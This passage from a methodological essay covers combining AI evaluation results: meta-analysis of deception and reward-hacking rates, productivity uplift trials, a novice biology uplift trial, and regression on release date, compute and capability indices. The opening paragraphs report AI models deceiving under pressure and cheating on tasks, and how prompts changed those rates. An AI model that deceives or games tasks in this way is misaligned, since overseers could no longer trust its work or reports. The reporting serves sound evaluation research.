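The neutral rates range from 2.5% to 90.8%, so their mean of about 50% is of little use. The effect of pressure is more consistent, with a standard deviation between models of 1.5 in log odds, compared with 2.3 for the neutral rates. Pressure raised deception in six of the seven models, and the Claude result is four deceptive responses against two, which is compatible with no effect.

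A standard deviation of 1.5 is still very large. The average odds ratio is about 4.2, but the prediction interval for an eighth model runs from about 0.1 to about 200. The effect of pressure also varies by model, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 look equally honest under neutral conditions but very different under pressure. Which model looks more affected can depend on the scale. Pressure affected Qwen more than Kimi in percentage points (25 against 17.5), but less by odds ratio.

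The effect of a mitigation can even change direction. If each cell in the table of Claude models represents 40 runs, the five odds ratios for the prompt against cheating are compatible with a single value. Their pooled estimate is 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.69), and Cochran's Q is 4.2, close to the 4 expected by chance. However, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, includes a version of the test in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. With the prompt, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. A pooled effect from coding tasks would have predicted a fall for both.

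An analysis that pools differences should include a random slope for each model and report a prediction interval alongside the individual results. Pooling differences doesn't correct for models recognising a test if the pressure applied in the experiment itself reveals the test. A regulator also needs the baseline rate for the specific model, since an odds ratio of 0.45 would lower a 40% cheating rate to 23% and a 5% rate to 2.3%.

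## Combining studies of productivity and other human uplift

Unlike most studies of misbehaviour, nearly all uplift studies report a contrast, so they avoid many of the problems of pooling raw rates. But the contrast can still change over time, because both the AI tools and the way people work without them change.

### Two syntheses of productivity studies

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) looked for studies from 2023 onward that measured how generative AI changed the quantity or quality of people's work. They found 45 and could express the results of 41 as percentage changes, which gave 1,161 estimates. Thirty-three of the 41 were randomised experiments, and the rest used events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Their preferred figure is a 16.7% gain.

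That figure depends on how they weighted the estimates and how they corrected for publication bias.

| Weighting | No correction | Linear correction | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | 26.2% | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| By precision, assuming one true effect | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Random effects | 18.9% | 7.3% | 17.7% |
| Three-level (estimates within studies) | 20.4% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
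| Three-level, with correlated errors within a study (preferred) | 16.7% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

The second row uses the common-effect model, in which a few very precise estimates close to zero dominate the others. It is not credible here, since I squared is 99.9%. The corrections assume that small, imprecise studies are published mainly when their results are large. The linear version regresses each estimate on its standard error and takes the intercept, which is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study. The squared version uses the squared standard error instead. By convention, analysts use the linear version to check whether any effect remains and, if it does, report the squared version. The linear estimate of 7.4% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it passes the check, and the reported figure goes back up to 16.7%.

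Coupé and Wu conclude that publication bias is not a major factor. Their preferred model gives some reason to doubt this, because in its linear version the link between imprecision and large effects is more than five standard errors from zero. But small studies may also differ for reasons other than publication bias, such as shorter tasks. A range of 7% to 17% describes this evidence better than 17% alone.

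Economists use such numbers to forecast growth. Coupé and Wu note that Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's overall cost savings used a gain of 27% per task, the average of two studies. Their own estimate draws on many more studies, but it is not specific to any generation of AI. They tested whether effects differed between experiments and other designs, software and other work, quantity and quality, and ChatGPT and other tools. They did not test for differences by model release date, and "ChatGPT" covers several models. The only large difference was between quantity (22.5%) and quality (8.0%), and it was not statistically significant.

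Maier and colleagues looked only at programmers and excluded studies that relied on self-reported productivity. Their pooled g was 0.33, but the prediction interval calculated earlier is wide, from about −0.7 to 1.4. At least four of their 14 studies also appear in Coupé and Wu's list, so the two positive averages are not independent evidence.

The setting of the study accounted for about 36% of the variation between true effects:

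| Setting | Effects pooled | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Company | 4 | 0.19 |
| Open-source project | 5 | 0.01 |

Only the laboratory figure differs significantly from zero. Differences in setting leave most of the variation unexplained. If 64% of the tau squared of 0.22 remains, the standard deviation of true effects within a setting is about 0.38, and a new study's true effect could lie 0.8 above or below its setting's mean.

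The reason the laboratory results are larger is also unclear. Maier and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias, and all seven laboratory effects fall in the higher-risk group. The six lower-risk effects average 0.08 and the higher-risk ones 0.50, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.089). Short, well-defined tasks may gain more from AI, or weaker designs may exaggerate the gain, and these 16 effects cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the laboratory figure of 0.73 is a poor guide for an official buying assistants for ordinary office work.

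Their separate analysis of students shows how much the effect of AI depends on the outcome measured. The pooled effect on programming exams was 0.14, but this average combines two different outcomes. The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam, which measures what they can do with it, and −0.06 when they could not, which measures what they learned.

### Why a running average hides a trend

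When Maier and colleagues added their studies one at a time in date order, a method called cumulative meta-analysis, the running estimate stayed flat. They interpreted this as suggesting that the models' raw capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

The method is a poor test of that idea. With equal weights, each new result moves the average by only a fraction of its distance from it:

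$$\bar y_k = \bar y_{k-1} + \frac{y_k-\bar y_{k-1}}{k}$$

The six invented trials show the result.

| Trial | Its own effect | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The newest model's effect is ten times the oldest one's, but the running average ends at half the newest effect. If effects rise in a straight line, the running average rises half as fast, so it falls further behind with every study. Cumulative meta-analysis suits a drug whose effect is fixed, because the running average then shows when the evidence became strong enough to act on.

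The lag gets worse as a synthesis grows. If the four effects published in 2025 had each been 0.3 higher, a near doubling of the average gain, the final estimate of Maier and colleagues would have risen by about 0.08, assuming roughly equal weights. That is well inside a confidence interval that extends 0.25 to either side. *AutoAnalysis* is far larger, with 451 experiments on whether AI improves people's performance. Its outlier check flagged 49 of them as significantly different from what the other experiments predicted, about twice as many as chance alone should produce, but none as influential. No single result can move such a large average much, which protects the estimate from one bad study but also means that the first results from a new model generation will barely change it.

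The flat running average does not rule out a steep rise, because the studies differed in setting as well as date. The three effects published in 2022 and 2023 all came from laboratories, whereas three of the four published in 2025 came from open-source projects, where gains were smallest. If every effect had equalled the average for its setting, the yearly means would have fallen from 0.73 for 2022–23 to 0.33 for 2024 and 0.19 for 2025. Better tools could therefore have offset the move to harder settings and kept the running average steady. This is only a possibility, because the setting averages come from the same 16 effects and may reflect the age of the tools.

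Publication year is also a weak proxy for the age of the model. One 2025 paper studied GitHub Copilot when it ran on GPT-3. In Maier and colleagues' list of studies, nine of the 16 effects come from GPT-3 and its close relatives, including GPT-3.5, and five have no stated model. Only two come from named later models, GPT-4o in a laboratory and Claude Sonnet in open-source projects.

A proper test would record the model behind each effect, use its release date (or a measure of its capability) in place of the publication year, and compare studies with the same setting and outcome. Maier and colleagues preregistered an analysis of the underlying model but dropped it because descriptions of the models varied too much and several studies did not name one. They would have learned little from it anyway. With nine effects from old models and two from newer ones, and a standard deviation of 0.38 between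 true effects, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.29 even if every study were infinitely large. Newer models would have had to beat older ones by nearly 0.6, more than the whole pooled effect, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

The finding does support the more modest claim that published studies up to December 2025 do not show gains growing in step with scores on coding benchmarks. Those studies mostly measured the effect of assistants from the GPT-3 era. The finding is therefore useful to an auditor reviewing what a company got from Copilot in 2023, but it provides very little information about an agent that writes and tests a whole program by itself.

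### Three companies, one design

Pooling is much easier to defend when the studies share a tool, a period and an outcome. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. The outcome was the number of pull requests, the batches of code that developers submit for review, which all three companies track in the same software. Many developers who received access never used it, so the analysis estimates the gain for those who used Copilot because they were offered it.

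| Company | Gain in weekly pull requests | Standard error (points) | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Anonymous company | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Pooled | 26.1% | 10.3 | |

The anonymous company had the most developers, 3,054, but it gets the least weight because everyone there had access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without the tool. Cochran's Q is 0.6, below the 2 expected by chance, but standard errors this wide would hide large differences, so the low Q does not show that the effect was similar across companies. The pooled interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

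Two further analyses show that even this estimate is fragile. Comparing users with non-users over time, rather than relying only on random assignment, gives a pooled gain of 6.2% for the same three companies. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% loss, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the pooled gain to 21.3%. They left it out of the main analysis because it lacked data on who used Copilot, which is a sound reason.

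The 26% figure has a clear meaning because Copilot at the time was an autocompletion tool that suggested the next few lines of code. Cui and colleagues point out that if Copilot improved during the trials, weighting some weeks more heavily than others also changes which version of the effect they are estimating. The literature's problem of combining results across changing AI tools can therefore arise on a smaller scale within a trial of one product.

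### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) has run two trials of AI coding tools with experienced open-source developers who chose their own tasks. In both, METR randomized whether the developer could use AI on each task. The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers and 246 tasks. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In the last column below, a positive number means developers worked faster with AI.

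| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Gain in log speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −0.17 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +0.20 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +0.04 |

If the intervals are treated as 95% intervals, the common-effect formula gives a pooled gain of −0.02, or 2% slower, with an interval from about 10% slower to 8% faster. The table suggests that the effect changed sign within a year, but a reader who saw only the pooled estimate would conclude that AI coding tools make no difference. Subtracting the first row from the second gives a change of 0.37 in log speed, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.69. This comparison is rough, because the first row covers all 16 developers and the second covers only the ten who returned, who also had several more months of practice with AI.

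METR regards the later results as unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made these problems worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

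A few missing tasks can matter a great deal. One developer described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose that one task in 20 is of this type and never enters the trial, while the others show the new developers' average gain of 0.04. The average over all tasks is then

$$0.95\times0.04+0.05\times\ln 10 = 0.15$$

which is a speed gain of about 17% where the trial reports 4%. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled in the missing effects under assumptions that its author chose to favour large gains, and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%. That figure is a scenario for the upper end and not a best guess.

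This downward bias is a particular problem for a synthesis because it grows with each model generation, as better AI makes people less willing to work without it. Even a perfect regression on release date would show too shallow a trend, because the newest trials would underestimate uplift the most.

METR is considering several design changes. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, but METR expects that this would put off even more of the enthusiasts and give less precise results. It could also run shorter, better-paid experiments. Any of these may be an improvement, but switching designs in the middle of a series makes results harder to compare. Fixed tasks resemble laboratory studies, where Maier and colleagues found much larger gains. If METR's next trial used fixed tasks and found a large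 speed-up, either the new design or the new model could explain it. Running the old and new designs side by side once, with the same AI tools, would show how much of the change in results came from the design.

### The comparison group changes too

An uplift estimate is a difference between two groups, so it can change when the group without AI changes, even if the AI tool does not. The simplest case is a control group that gets hold of the tool. If using a tool raises output by $\delta$, and a share $a_T$ of the treatment group and $a_C$ of the control group use it, the difference between the groups is roughly

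$$(a_T-a_C)\,\delta$$

In Microsoft's trial of Copilot, 42.5% of the treatment group and 0.5% of the control group had adopted the tool shortly after two reminder emails in early 2023. Control-group developers then began asking for access, and the company ended the trial early. By January 2024, adoption had reached 75.6% in the treatment group and 64.0% in the control group. If Copilot raised its users' output by 26% throughout, the difference in output between the groups would have shrunk from 11% to 3% even though the tool had not changed. Cui and colleagues correct for this by using data on who adopted Copilot. Many studies lack such data, and if an analyst pools their raw differences, uplift will appear to fade as AI spreads.

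Researchers can block AI in the control group, but the resulting comparison becomes less realistic every year. Working without AI was normal in 2022, but by 2026 it means losing a tool that workers organise their work around. One of METR's participants compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the control group having to readjust to working without AI. The official's department would never face that comparison, since the realistic alternative to a new assistant is last year's assistant.

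Trials that compare a new assistant with an old one answer the official's question directly, and log ratios make it easy to combine their results with earlier ones. If old trials found that assistant A gave a gain of 0.25 on the log scale over no AI, and a new trial finds that assistant B gives 0.20 over A, then B's gain over no AI is 0.45, or 57%. This sum holds only if A would still have the same effect on today's workers and tasks, which is a strong assumption after two or three years. An experiment can avoid this assumption by randomly assigning workers to models of different ages, as one productivity experiment did with 13 models.

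As AI systems become able to do whole tasks, it also matters how people with AI compare with AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* separates augmentation, where people with AI outperform people without it, from synergy, where people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. It has 451 experiments on augmentation but only 54 on synergy. A study can find a large augmentation effect on a job where the human adds nothing to what the AI would produce alone, so the two kinds of result should never be averaged together.

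People also change what they work on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. Both can be right. For example, a researcher might spend 40 hours a week on core work without AI. With AI, she spends 20 hours on core work and 20 hours building data dashboards ten times faster than she could by hand. Reproducing that week without AI would take 220 hours, so her speed gain is 5.5-fold. If the dashboards are worth as much to her project as 24 hours of core work, the value of her week has risen from 40 to 44, or 10%. A study's result depends on whether it measures the tasks people would have done without AI or the tasks they do with it. The extraction form should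 therefore include this choice along with the tool and the date.

There are good reasons not to average surveys like this with experiments, even though surveys are cheap, easy to repeat and tempting as a substitute when trials become impractical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and in its first trial developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

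Comparing pooled surveys with pooled experiments would not isolate how much survey respondents exaggerate. As METR notes, most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were considerably better. A moderator for study type would therefore reflect the difference between model generations as well as people's optimism.

### Pooling tasks is different from pooling models

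Uplift also matters for safety, because AI could help untrained people do dangerous things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone.

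Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five, but no difference was statistically significant.

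To get more out of the data, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together after seeing the results. In outline, the log odds that person $i$ succeeds at task $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + u_i + (\beta+b_j)\,x_i, \qquad b_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{task}})$$

Here $\alpha_j$ reflects how hard the task is, $u_i$ is the person's skill, and $x_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest. The average effect of AI is $\beta$, and the effect on task $j$ differs from it by $b_j$. This is random-effects meta-analysis with tasks in place of studies. The model can also predict the effect on a sixth task of the same type by drawing a new $b_j$, just as a prediction interval predicts the effect in a new study.

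Hong and colleagues predicted that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, given the model and its starting assumptions.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%, and took the upper limit to mean that an average gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. The interval depends on the modelling choices because five tasks give little information about $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, but their alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

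The pooling covers tasks and people but not AI models, although the trial included many of them. Participants could switch freely between the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. Everyone in the AI group therefore had the same changing set of models, and nobody was assigned to a single one. In terms of the multilevel model for 40 effects from six models, the data contain only one value of the model effect, which isn't enough to estimate how much such effects vary. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is calculated as if that variation were zero.

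The interval leaves out any variation in the effect between model generations. On the log scale, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the effect also varied between generations with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.44 and the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 3.4. Even this wider interval does not allow for a trend towards newer models helping more. A regulator who quoted 2.62 as a limit on what AI can do for novices would be applying a result about the models of summer 2025 to all later ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because models, and people's skill in using them, will change.

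The control group in this trial will also be hard to reproduce. Hong and colleagues blocked AI chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show by default, and four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI tools. A repeat of the trial with newer models could block the same tools, which would keep the two results comparable, or give the control group ordinary internet access, which would come closer to measuring what a chatbot adds for a novice today. The second version would probably show a smaller gain from the same models. A synthesis that includes both should code them as different comparisons.

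## Regressing effects on release date, training compute or capability

Meta-regression tests for a trend more directly than a running average does. It replaces the single mean of a random-effects analysis with a line:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2_{\text{res}})$$

In this equation, $y_i$ is the effect in trial $i$, $x_i$ is a known characteristic of the trial, such as its model's release date, and $\beta_1$ is the change in the effect for each unit of $x$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is still sampling error, but $u_i$ is now the distance between a trial's true effect and the regression line, so $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$ measures only the variation that $x$ leaves unexplained. The analyst now assumes only partial exchangeability, the weaker condition described earlier.

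### A line through the six trials

With one predictor, the slope and its standard error are

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum w_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum w_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}, \qquad SE(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

In the six invented trials, release dates run from 0 to 2.5 years and every weight is 100. The slope is 70/437.5 = 0.16, with a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.25. The speed ratio between people with the assistant and people without it rises by about 17% with each year of model development.

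The line rises from 0.05 to 0.45 for the newest model, a 57% gain in speed, while the pooled mean is 0.25, a 28% gain. The fitted 0.45 has a standard error of 0.07, smaller than the 0.10 from the newest model's own trial, because the fit also uses the other five trials. Random-effects analysis shrank the newest model's result toward the pooled mean, from 0.50 to 0.41. For a buyer who believes that effects rise with release date, the line is a better target for shrinkage than the mean.

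Cochran's Q around the line is 2.8, below the 4 expected by chance, so the estimate of tau squared falls from 0.018 before fitting the line to zero afterward. Some software would report that release date "explains 100%" of the variation between studies, which is too strong a conclusion from six trials. A residual tau squared of up to 0.048, higher than the original estimate, is also compatible with these results at the 95% level.

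For this reason an analyst should not drop $u_i$ from the equation in advance. According to Cochrane training slides (2010), a regression without it is "likely to produce seriously misleading results" when effects vary, because it treats all the leftover variation as sampling error. If true effects scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the slope would be 0.11, and a slope of 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

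### When the setting changes along with the date

Suppose the first three trials were field studies in ordinary workplaces and the last three were laboratory studies with short, set tasks. The analyst can add a second predictor that is 1 for laboratory studies and 0 for field studies. The table compares three regressions on the same six results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Predictors | Slope per year | Extra effect in the laboratory | Residual Q (expected by chance) | Newest model in the field |
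|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.16 (0.05) | | 2.8 (4) | 0.45 (0.07) |
| Setting | | 0.27 (0.08) | 3.3 (4) | 0.12 (0.06) |
| Both | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.17) | 2.3 (3) | 0.32 (0.21) |

When both predictors are in the equation, the slope falls to 0.10 and its standard error doubles. The reason is the correlation $r$ between them:

$$SE(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{4.375\,(1-r^2)}}$$

4.375 is the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean. $r$ is 0.88, so $1-r^2$ is 0.23 and the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Neither coefficient differs clearly from zero, although together they explain the results far better than a single mean. Something changed between the early and late trials, but we can't tell from these six results whether it was the models or the setting.

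The official wants to know what the newest model will do in a working department, but no trial tested a recent model in one. The three regressions fit about equally well and predict speed gains of 57%, 12% and 37%. The third has an interval from 9% slower to about twice as fast, which fairly represents the uncertainty. Reporting only the first regression would have given an interval of 36% to 81%.

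If the researchers had alternated field and laboratory studies, the correlation would have been weak and the standard error of the slope would have stayed at 0.05 with the same six trials. Real studies seldom alternate so neatly. In the productivity studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, the change of setting could hide a trend rather than create a false one. Randomisation within each trial does not solve this because, as Cochrane's handbook explains, people are not randomised to trials, so any comparison between trials is observational. The handbook suggests calculating the correlations between study characteristics, which makes sense to do before fitting any model.

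### Three candidate predictors

Release date, training compute and a capability index are all ways of putting a number on "newer" or "better".

| Predictor | What it measures | Where it is missing | What else changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Position in time | Studies that don't name an exact version | Study designs, tasks, users' skill, control groups |
| Training compute | Scale of the training run | Most closed models | Release date and the developer's budget |
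| Capability index | Performance on benchmarks | Models with few published scores | Release date and the developer's attention to benchmarks |

Release date is the easiest of the three predictors to collect but the hardest to interpret, because it reflects everything that changed over the same years. Cochrane's handbook advises against using a similar predictor, year of publication, because a link with it is rarely informative and tends to prompt a search for other things that changed over time. This objection is weaker for AI models, since the product being tested does change from year to year, but a slope on release date still doesn't show which change mattered.

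Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has a physical meaning and, on a logarithmic scale, a fairly regular relationship with benchmark scores. The main difficulty is getting the figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, can estimate compute for only some of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses compute figures for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. For large proprietary models, it had to rely on one website's estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, but its main findings held when those models were left out.

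Training compute figures usually cover only the final training run, but Epoch AI notes that developers also spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. The figures also leave out the compute a reasoning model uses while answering, which is why Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. Since most current frontier models reason before they answer, training compute is a worse predictor for new studies than for old ones.

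Even a correct training compute figure gives only a rough idea of how good a model is. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By their fitted slope, if a model at the 10th percentile scored 50% on a benchmark, one at the 90th would score 78% with the same compute.

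### How Epoch AI builds its capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Gringras and Salahshoor used to compare tested models with the frontier, is the most useful of the three predictors for many syntheses because, unlike release date, it separates model tiers. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but few models have taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method links models that took different benchmarks through the benchmarks they share with other models, much as common opponents make it possible to rank chess players who have never met.

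Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation, which comes from educational testing:

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, measured by its ECI, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty very well, but gives little information about models far above or below it.

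Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model and publishes a 90% credible interval for each ECI score. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information. The equation leaves the scale undetermined, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute figures, so any link between the ECI and either of them is an empirical finding.

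The case for a single capability score is that different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so the general score may understate their capability in studies of programmers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the model from one skill to four.

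Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These help in comparing models, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is rescaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. So an analyst can't use them to test whether uplift in coding grew faster because coding ability did.

A meta-regression depends on the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their ranking. A straight line on the ECI assumes that going from 100 to 110 adds as much uplift as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI says equal steps on its index should in theory be equally impressive, but that other quantities need not be linear in it. For instance, at the index's launch, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good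 y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions dictate the size of the steps. This is correct, and the practical response is to refit the regression with a transformed score and see whether the conclusion changes.

Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index, so an analyst should save the version used. Developers report some of the scores and may pick favourable ones, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. Each score is an estimate, and random error in a predictor pulls the fitted slope toward zero.

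A capability index can give an analyst information that release date does not. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve main benchmarks in the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common. Release date predicted that factor with an R² of 0.505, so it explained about half of the variance in general capability across these models.

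When Zhu removed the linear trend in date from every benchmark, the main factor's share fell 14.9 points to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, since its interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The R² between date and capability is more useful for a synthesis. If the two share half their variation, including both in a regression makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large, which is tolerable with enough studies. The overlap would be greater among studies that tested only flagship models, because much of the variation in capability unrelated to date comes from developers releasing small and large models at the same time.

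### Why compute and date are hard to separate

The newest frontier models usually have the most training compute. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the best-scoring model of the last period, which ended in the first quarter of 2025, had almost 5,000 times the compute of the best-scoring model of the first period, which ended in the third quarter of 2023. Training methods also improved over the same years.

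Suppose the training compute of the six models in the invented trials, in powers of ten above the oldest model, was 0, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8. Compute then grew about fivefold a year, with small irregularities.

| Predictors | Slope per year | Slope per tenfold compute | Fitted effect, newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.16 (0.05) | | 0.45 |
| Compute | | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.47 |
| Both | −0.28 (0.28) | 0.64 (0.40) | 0.48 |

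With both predictors in the equation, newer models seem to help people less and compute seems to matter two and a half times as much as before. Both estimates are unreliable, as the standard errors suggest. Date and compute have a correlation of 0.985, so the estimates depend on small irregularities in the data, and a different error in one trial could reverse them. The fitted effect for the newest model hardly changes, so either predictor is adequate for describing models within the range of the data. But the first two rows disagree about what happens if compute stops growing, because the regression on date predicts continued gains and the regression on compute predicts none.

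Separating the effect of compute from that of release date requires models released at the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. Mertens and colleagues' data include hundreds of small open models, and those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. They estimated that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log odds of a correct answer, and that general progress in methods between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

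Ho and colleagues instead estimated the effect of compute only within families of models trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families, all of them Meta's Llama models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the estimates ranged across families from no improvement to 50-fold. At the frontier, capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year, and progress in methods with compute held fixed could account for anything from 0.1 to 0.5 of that. Uplift trials and jailbreak studies are much less suited to this kind of estimate than either of these projects, because they each test a few well-known models and seldom test small and large models from the same month.

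### An invented release date

A trend can also be mistaken for the effect of a particular model. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer reached roughly double its earlier level in the tenth month after the announcement.

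To see whether better models had caused the rise, He and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each developer's monthly pull requests on a step for each of three Claude releases, which switched on in the first full month after the launch and stayed on. The regression also included a baseline for each developer, a step for the announcement, and the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated. In a separate regression, they replaced the three releases with an invented one in August 2025, when no new model came out.

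| Release | Coefficient | Implied change in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | −0.123 | −12% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | −0.208 | −19% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | +0.613 | +85% |
| Invented (August 2025) | −0.236 | −21% |

The invented release had a larger estimated effect than two of the three real ones, in the same direction. Taken literally, the real coefficients mean that Opus 4.5 made developers a fifth less productive and that its successor nearly doubled their output three months later. He and colleagues conclude that the steps reflected drift over time, not the models' capability. Spending on AI per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so every release came during a steep rise in use, and the company's records did not show which model anyone was using. The odd signs probably arise because accumulated use grew early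 while output grew most in 2026, so the steps correct downward in the autumn and upward in the spring.

Testing a single invented date provides limited evidence. The August step stayed on through April 2026, so it also covers the months after the real launches and could contain some of their effects. But the estimate is negative, and better models are unlikely to have cut output by a fifth. A stronger test would repeat the regression for every month without a launch and check whether the estimates for the real releases stand out from that range. The test shows only that this design can't measure the effect of the new models, which may still have made a difference.

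The estimated effect of adopting AI at the company also depends on how the regression handles calendar time. In the baseline regression, developers produced 42% more pull requests in months when they used AI. When He and colleagues added a term for each calendar month, to absorb anything that affected the whole company, the figure fell to 22%. Two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is plausible, but the estimates still range from 14% to 42%.

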